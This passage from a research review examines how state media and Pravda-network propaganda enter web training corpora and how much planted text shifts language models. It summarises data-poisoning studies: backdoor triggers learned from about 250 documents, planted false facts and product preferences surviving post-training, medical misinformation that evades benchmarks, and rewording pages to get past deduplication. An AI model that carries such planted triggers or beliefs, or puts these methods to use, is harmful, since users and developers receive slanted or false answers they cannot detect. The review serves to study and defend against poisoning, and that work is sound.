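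The researchers cut documents into pieces of at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them come to no more than 3.3 million tokens, about a sixth of the estimate for the 40,000 archived Pravda pages. Even so, the Pravda pages might not be enough to slant a model in ordinary pretraining, because the experiment removed dilution by design. The extra training used only state news and came last, when new text tends to have the most influence. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens, along with other accounts of the same events.

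Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The experiment also had no training set of independent reporting on Chinese politics, so it can't show how much competing coverage would offset the slant. It does show that, without that coverage, scripted news shifts a model more than other text on similar subjects does.

In three further studies, commercial models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A comparison of 37 countries found the same tendency in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

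### State media in 114 languages

The China study identified state text by its wording. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026) identifies state media by web address, which is cruder but works for many countries at once. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb2.

Many of these are repeats. Keeping only the latest version from each address reduces the total to 58 million. Almost all of the reduction is in English, which falls from 79 million articles to 21 million, while the other languages fall only from 39 million to 37 million. News articles tend to stay online unchanged, so the same article appears in several snapshots. In a sample of 3,000 repeated pages, 59% were identical, and the rest differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout. The smaller total better measures how much state media there is, but the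 larger one is closer to what a model is trained on, since training on all of FineWeb would include each English article almost four times on average.

State media make up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot. This figure has the same weakness as token share, because most web pages have nothing to do with news. The researchers agree that news pages alone would be a better denominator, but they did not count them. If one page in 20 were news, for example, state media would supply 4% to 12% of the news pages.

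The share is much higher in some small languages:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Part of this from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
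| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some outlets have no label in the database, so the remainder isn't always independent. A high share of state media can also be harmless or even good for a model. The Nynorsk pages and nearly all the Hausa ones come from public broadcasters with editorial independence.

The Uyghur figure represents only about 30,000 pages, and is high partly because there is so little text in the language. Those pages may not all reflect Beijing's view. The study doesn't break them down by country, and some may come from the Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that the database now classes as controlled. But the figure shows how little text it takes to be prominent in a small language. If someone added 40,000 propaganda pages to a Uyghur collection the size of the study's, they would make up 19%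 of it.

State outlets' own sites supply 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2, while Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated wording in 1.64% of Chinese pages in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, so the eightfold gap is only a rough guide, but a gap like this would result if most official text reached the corpus through other people's websites. Counting pages by web address may therefore understate the percentages for other languages too.

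### Why the controlled share reached 93%

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. This sounds as if controlled outlets had flooded the web, but the outlets' shares of all English pages tell a different story. They can be estimated from the study's figures:

| | 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
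| Controlled outlets' part of this | 39% | 64% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.01% |

Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. Since 2017, controlled outlets' share of all English pages has fallen by about half, but their share of state media pages has risen because independent outlets almost disappeared. The researchers attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out of crawling, since the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled ones changed far less. They date the jump from late 2024, but their figures for individual snapshots show that it began earlier. Controlled outlets supplied about 70% of state media pages in late 2023, around 80% for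 most of 2024, and more than 90% from spring 2025.

Some of the 93% comes from relabelling US broadcasters in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so relabelling doesn't explain the trend.

A model trained on the 2025 snapshots gets about the same share of its English text from state-controlled outlets as one trained on the 2013 snapshots, but roughly a twentieth of the share from broadcasters such as the BBC. Private newspapers, which the dataset doesn't cover, could make up for some of the loss where they still allow crawling.

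### Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea

WorldStateMedia also provides partial evidence of topic share on a subject the Pravda network covers. The researchers took 269,001 articles from controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets, used language models to extract the factual statements, and grouped these by topic. The English part contained 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. More than 1,100 of the English part's 1,476 topics had statements only from Russian outlets. On most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements.

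The balance was much more even in Russian and Ukrainian. Russian outlets supplied 64.6% of the statements about the 2014 referendum in Crimea, and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of those about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned.

These percentages cover only controlled outlets in two countries, so they are not topic shares in the full corpus. Reuters, the BBC and thousands of other publishers have also written about Crimea in English, and including their work would bring the Russian share far below 95%. The figures do show that Ukraine's state outlets contribute very little English text. The amount of English training text that contradicts the Russian account therefore depends mostly on publishers in other countries, and many of those publishers now block crawlers.

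### From state broadcasters to copy sites

Russian state outlets have 8.26 million pages in English FineWeb, about 200 times as many as the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 8.26 million includes repeats. If Russian state media pages repeat as often as the English average, they represent about 2.2 million distinct articles, or 55 times the Pravda total. However, these pages have passed FineWeb's filters and the Pravda pages have not, so the real gap is wider. The Pravda count is also a few months more recent, and the network's presence in the archive was growing quickly.

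In English, then, the Kremlin's message reaches training data mainly through state media such as RT, TASS and Sputnik. The Pravda network adds comparatively little, and much of that repeats reports from those outlets.

Two findings about established outlets also apply to copy sites, because neither depends on who runs the website. Text that serves a government can pass the filters and duplicate removal of a well-known corpus, and it can make up a much larger share of the text on political subjects than of the corpus as a whole.

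The strength of the effect is less likely to carry over to the Pravda network. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of one kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The Pravda network publishes a lot, but its text comes from many Telegram channels and news agencies that word things differently, and machine translation adds further variation. It also publishes mostly in other countries' languages, in which local newspapers cover the same events.

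The Chinese state can also censor competing accounts, which raises its share of the text on a subject even if it publishes nothing new. The Pravda network can't remove articles from a French newspaper's website. Chinese companies, local governments and bloggers also reuse official wording, which spreads it to domains that no blocklist covers. The Pravda network has gained some links from Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that ordinary websites reprint its articles on a similar scale.

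Small languages are the main exception. The network translates Russian state media into languages in which the original outlets publish little or nothing, so it may be the first to put a claim into crawlable text in those languages. Dilution works well against the network's English articles on the war as a whole, but offers little protection in such cases. FineWeb2 can't yet show how common these cases are, because its pages stop in mid-2024, before the network published most of its articles.

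## How much surviving text changes a model

In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden response in a language model, however much other text it trained on. The experiments don't support the popular inference that 250 propaganda articles would be enough to plant a false claim, because nothing else in the training data competed with the hidden response. When researchers have planted claims that other text contradicts, they have mostly used thousands of documents or made the false version a large part of the training text on the subject. But text seems to have only slightly less effect on a model when its source is dubious, and later training doesn't reliably remove a claim that a model has learned.

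### Share or number of documents

Researchers measure the amount of planted text either as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. If the effect depends on the share, a propagandist has to plant twice as much text for the same effect whenever the corpus doubles, but a larger corpus gives no protection if the effect depends on the number.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models read far more clean text. Each planted document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger, then produces gibberish. They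 scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Models of every size learned the response from 250 planted documents but not from 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and this twentyfold difference in share had almost no effect on the result.

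Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They found it again when they planted a trigger during fine-tuning. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

### What a trigger lacks and a disputed claim has

A larger corpus didn't weaken the trigger because the extra text contained nothing about what should follow it. The planted documents were all of the text on their "subject" at every corpus size, so the result is equally consistent with topic share mattering and with the number of documents mattering.

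A disputed claim has competition, and the competition grows with the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents that contradict a claim, and a propagandist adds 250 that support it. A corpus 20 times as large, collected in the same way, would have about 20,000 contradicting documents:

| | Smaller corpus | Corpus 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the text after a trigger phrase | 100% | 100% |
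| Share of the text on a disputed claim | 20% | 1.2% |

An invented story that nobody has rebutted is more like the trigger, because the propagandist supplies nearly all the text about it. Even then, 250 is only a guess at how many documents it would take to teach a model the story. The trigger is one fixed string with one simple effect, while a model that has absorbed a story has to repeat it in answer to questions worded in many ways. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data.

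The planted text changed the largest model's behavior even though it made up less than two millionths of that model's training data, which weakens the simplest form of the dilution argument.

### Planted preferences and medical errors

An earlier study came closer to testing belief. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. One attack used no trigger and consisted of chats in which an assistant always took the same side in a given comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

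The researchers then trained the models as assistants, first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. On held-out questions, the assistants still leaned towards the planted side in both kinds of comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model answered that California is larger than Texas and made up an area for each.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that planted text can override facts that the rest of the corpus gets right, but it used a large amount of planted text. If the 100 million planted tokens covered all 100 comparisons, each comparison got about a million, equal to 2,000 articles of 500 tokens that all agree. The paper's better-known figure of 0.001% doesn't apply to beliefs, because the researchers tested smaller amounts only with a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish.

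In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile with false medical text. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

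*Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news report on the study, says that the team used ChatGPT to write 150,000 false articles on general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The team trained six models on corrupted versions of the dataset and collected 5,400 samples of their writing for medical experts to review. These were the team's own experimental models, although NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the attack as one on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

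In a corpus of FineWeb's size, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of 500 tokens, more than seven times the number of archived pages from the English-language Pravda site. The false articles were also concentrated on a few medical subjects, so their share of the text on those subjects must have been far above 0.001%. The study is good evidence that a small share of tokens can do damage when it is concentrated on a few subjects, but weaker evidence about a network that copies articles on everything from air accidents to town festivals.

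### True and false versions in fixed proportions

Topic share is easier to study when researchers control both sides of a dispute. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some statements gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one (a tiger instead of a cheetah). They wrote the statements in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share that was false:

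| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version, whatever the share of false statements. The models gave the false version less often than its share of the new text would suggest, probably because they had learned the right answers in their original pretraining. When only one statement in ten was false, the damage was small.

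The models' preferences tended to stay the same for a long time and then flip suddenly, so finding no change at one dose doesn't show that a slightly higher dose is safe. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models had presumably been trained on much more text about them. Heavy past coverage may therefore protect a fact less than expected when the new text is mostly false. The false answers carried over only imperfectly into other languages, which suggests that a network publishing in 47 languages can't rely on its output in one language to change answers in the others.

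The last text the models trained on contained only these statements, so other text didn't dilute them as it would in ordinary pretraining. The same was true of the experiment with extra pretraining on Chinese state-scripted news. The percentages show how models respond to the balance within a subject, but they can't be used to predict how a model would respond to the same balance scattered through trillions of tokens.

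Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids the influence of earlier learning by training small models from scratch. Every mathematical problem in the main corpora appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones that the error-making program could have produced:

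share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, so it slightly favored correct solutions. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so none favored correct solutions. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

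In one exception, a false rule that changed only the first step of a calculation lost out slightly to the correct version, and Krestnikov can't explain why. Arithmetic is also very different from politics. But if the main finding carries over, a model would tend to discount random machine-translation errors, such as a mistranslated surname, but not a story that is the same in every copy. A propagandist who publishes several incompatible explanations of one event would probably do worse than one who sticks to a single explanation.

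### How often a claim has to appear

Earlier research cited by Krestnikov links a model's accuracy on a fact to the number of training documents that mention it, but doesn't show how many documents a model needs to learn a new claim.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a rough figure for how much fine-tuning text it takes to change a model. They had a language model write documents that treated a false claim as true, in forms such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long. The model typically began to treat the claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

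The number of documents needed to change a model depends on how plausible the claim is. By 10,000 documents, the model readily accepted believable falsehoods, such as an invented decision by a golfer. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, needed more documents and held up less well under challenge. Most war propaganda is believable in this sense, because a false report about a general or a weapons shipment doesn't conflict with anything fundamental that a model has learned.

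Slocum and colleagues also tested replacing many differently worded documents with fewer, repeated ones while keeping the length of training fixed. This made little difference for plausible claims, but the model's rate of agreement with one very implausible claim fell from 80% to 50% when it trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones.

In another test, researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how much the documents differed from one another. Close paraphrases of one text worked about as well as diverse documents when they asked the model about the claim directly, but diverse documents worked much better when a task involved the claim only indirectly. For example, a model that has learned a false baking temperature from diverse documents uses it when writing code for an oven.

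Mass-published text is therefore suited to teaching a model to repeat a claim, but not to making the claim influence its other answers. Deduplication also makes the model less likely to repeat the claim, because it may leave only a few of 5,000 near-identical pages produced from a template, far fewer than in these experiments. Rewording the pages gets them past deduplication and adds the variety that makes a claim influence other answers.

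The important count is the number of distinct articles that support one claim. If it took at least 2,000 documents to change a model, a single claim would have to appear in 5% of the roughly 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, even if every page survived cleaning. If only 5,400 pages survived, which is one of the illustrative figures based on planted comments, the claim would have to appear in more than a third of them. Few claims are likely to be that common, because the network copies so much routine news. Russian state media, with an estimated 2.2 million distinct English articles in FineWeb, could reach 2,000 on many subjects without the network.

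This minimum comes from fine-tuning on one claim at a time, with the false documents making up half of the text. Ordinary pretraining could need more, because the documents are spread out and the model can forget them between exposures. But spreading them out may not weaken their effect much. In the English-to-German experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more planted documents in total when each training step contained more of them. They suspect that the number of separate steps containing planted text matters.

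### What remains of a false story

An experiment with real misinformation shows that concentrated exposure can change a model with far less text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales, but police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

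The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text, about 4,500 of which came from 100 passages of the posts. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. The copies then wrote summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires in response to 12 prompts, 10 of which did not mention arson. The false claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

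The answers were less consistent about the number. Only seven of the 15 gave 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but said "arrests for arson" still produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers, while passages with the inflated figure and accurate wording never produced it.

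Machine translation garbles names and figures, and copies of a report may disagree about them. The bushfire results suggest that these errors would do little to protect a model, because the general story survives changes in the details. For the same reason, searching a model's answers for one exact false figure is a poor test for propaganda. However, the bushfire posts made up 1.76% of the text in a short final stage of training, a concentration that the Pravda network could not come close to in ordinary pretraining.

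### Source cues and warnings

A model can learn that a source makes a claim without learning to make the claim itself. For instance, Llama completed the RT article on biological laboratories almost perfectly, which shows that it had memorized the wording, but not that it would present the story to a user as true. How it would present the story may depend on whether models learn which sources are unreliable.

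*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* states that language models inherently lack the ability to recognise and disregard poisoned data. That is a little too strong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn a limited form of distrust. Their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model had two stages:

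1. The model trained on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
2. The model trained on new statements with the same two strings, this time without any questions or answers to show which were right.

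Afterwards, the model used the new statements with the reliable string more than those with the unreliable one. It had learned which source to rely on and applied this to new information. The difference was small but consistent, and it was greater in larger models. In one test, though, the model made even better use of statements with a string it had never seen, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

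Real web pages have no labels as clear as the strings in the first stage, which were perfect. Corpora usually store a page's web address separately from the text the model reads, so a model would have to recognise a Pravda page from its style or a source line. To discount the page, the model would also need it to look unreliable compared with the rest of the corpus. If thousands of other pages repeat the same TASS report, a Pravda copy predicts other text quite well, and training does little to make the model discount it.

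Slocum and colleagues tested whether the cited source matters in more realistic documents and found hardly any effect. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the model accepted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests. Quality classifiers similarly give more weight to an expert tone than to who is speaking.

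Explicit warnings don't work well either. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat it as true. This happened even when the documents repeated the warning many times or presented the claim as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source, according to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold, and models trained on the flagged documents still predicted that he would beat an amateur runner "by a massive margin".

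A debunking article could therefore spread the claim it debunks, at least if it does little more than quote the claim and call it false. Stating what happened instead seems to help. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, cut the rate at which models accepted the six claims to 39.9% on average, which is still high. The corrected Facebook posts in the bushfire experiment worked better, perhaps because they gave the police's account in place of the false one.

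These experiments used fine-tuning, so the flagged claims were more concentrated than they would be in pretraining data, which also includes a great deal of ordinary reporting on the same events. Still, the results suggest that counting fact-checks as text against a claim can overstate how well the corpus protects a model.

### What later training can undo

Studies disagree about how much the effects of planted text survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false comparisons survived. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish also survived, even at 0.001% of the data, but one meant to make it comply with harmful requests did not. Graf and colleagues later found that most of a planted preference between rival companies faded after fine-tuning.

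The amount of planted text doesn't explain the disagreement. If Zhang and colleagues divided theirs evenly among 100 comparisons, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained, at the highest dose, on roughly 50 times as much text about its one comparison as Zhang and colleagues' models were about each of theirs. Model size might explain part of it, since Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion. The two teams also used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added a round of preference training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive post-training, so their figure of 250 documents applies only to models that haven't been through it.

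DFRLab holds that retraining is the only fix for propaganda a model has absorbed. No experiment has tested this on propaganda absorbed during pretraining, but experiments with planted text offer some evidence on alternatives to retraining.

The simplest way to undo the effect of planted text is to keep training the model on clean text. This slowly weakened a trigger that Souly and colleagues had planted to make a model switch to German, though the speed varied with how they had planted it. The same approach failed for false facts. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals for several countries, then trained it further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of prompts on which the model began its answer with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

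Training on the true capitals did much better. Afterwards, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers also tested them with a game in which a fixed rule picks a capital from eight cards, based on the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. The corrected models' answers led to the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals.

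That was the result when false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers kept the true statements and added false ones, the corrected models still picked the right card 82.7% of the time. Web corpora are closer to the second case because propaganda rarely displaces every accurate account of an event. Correction should therefore work better for most disputed claims than it did in the first case, but a developer would have to test more than direct questions to be sure.

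Instructing a model to be sceptical has less effect. When Slocum and colleagues warned their models that recent training had included something false and told them to answer from common sense, the models repeated most of the planted claims only slightly less often. Churina and colleagues recovered the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying internal activations from a clean version of the model, but a developer who has a clean version could use that instead.

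Another option is to check the model's answers without changing the model. Alber and colleagues compared medical output with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method would be hard to apply to propaganda because a disputed political claim seldom has a reference that everyone accepts.

On this evidence, a developer can often stop a model from repeating a known false claim without retraining. Nobody has shown that any of these methods removes every effect of the claim, or that they work on claims the developer hasn't identified. Full retraining also requires the developer to find the text first, because a model retrained on an unchanged corpus would learn the claim again.
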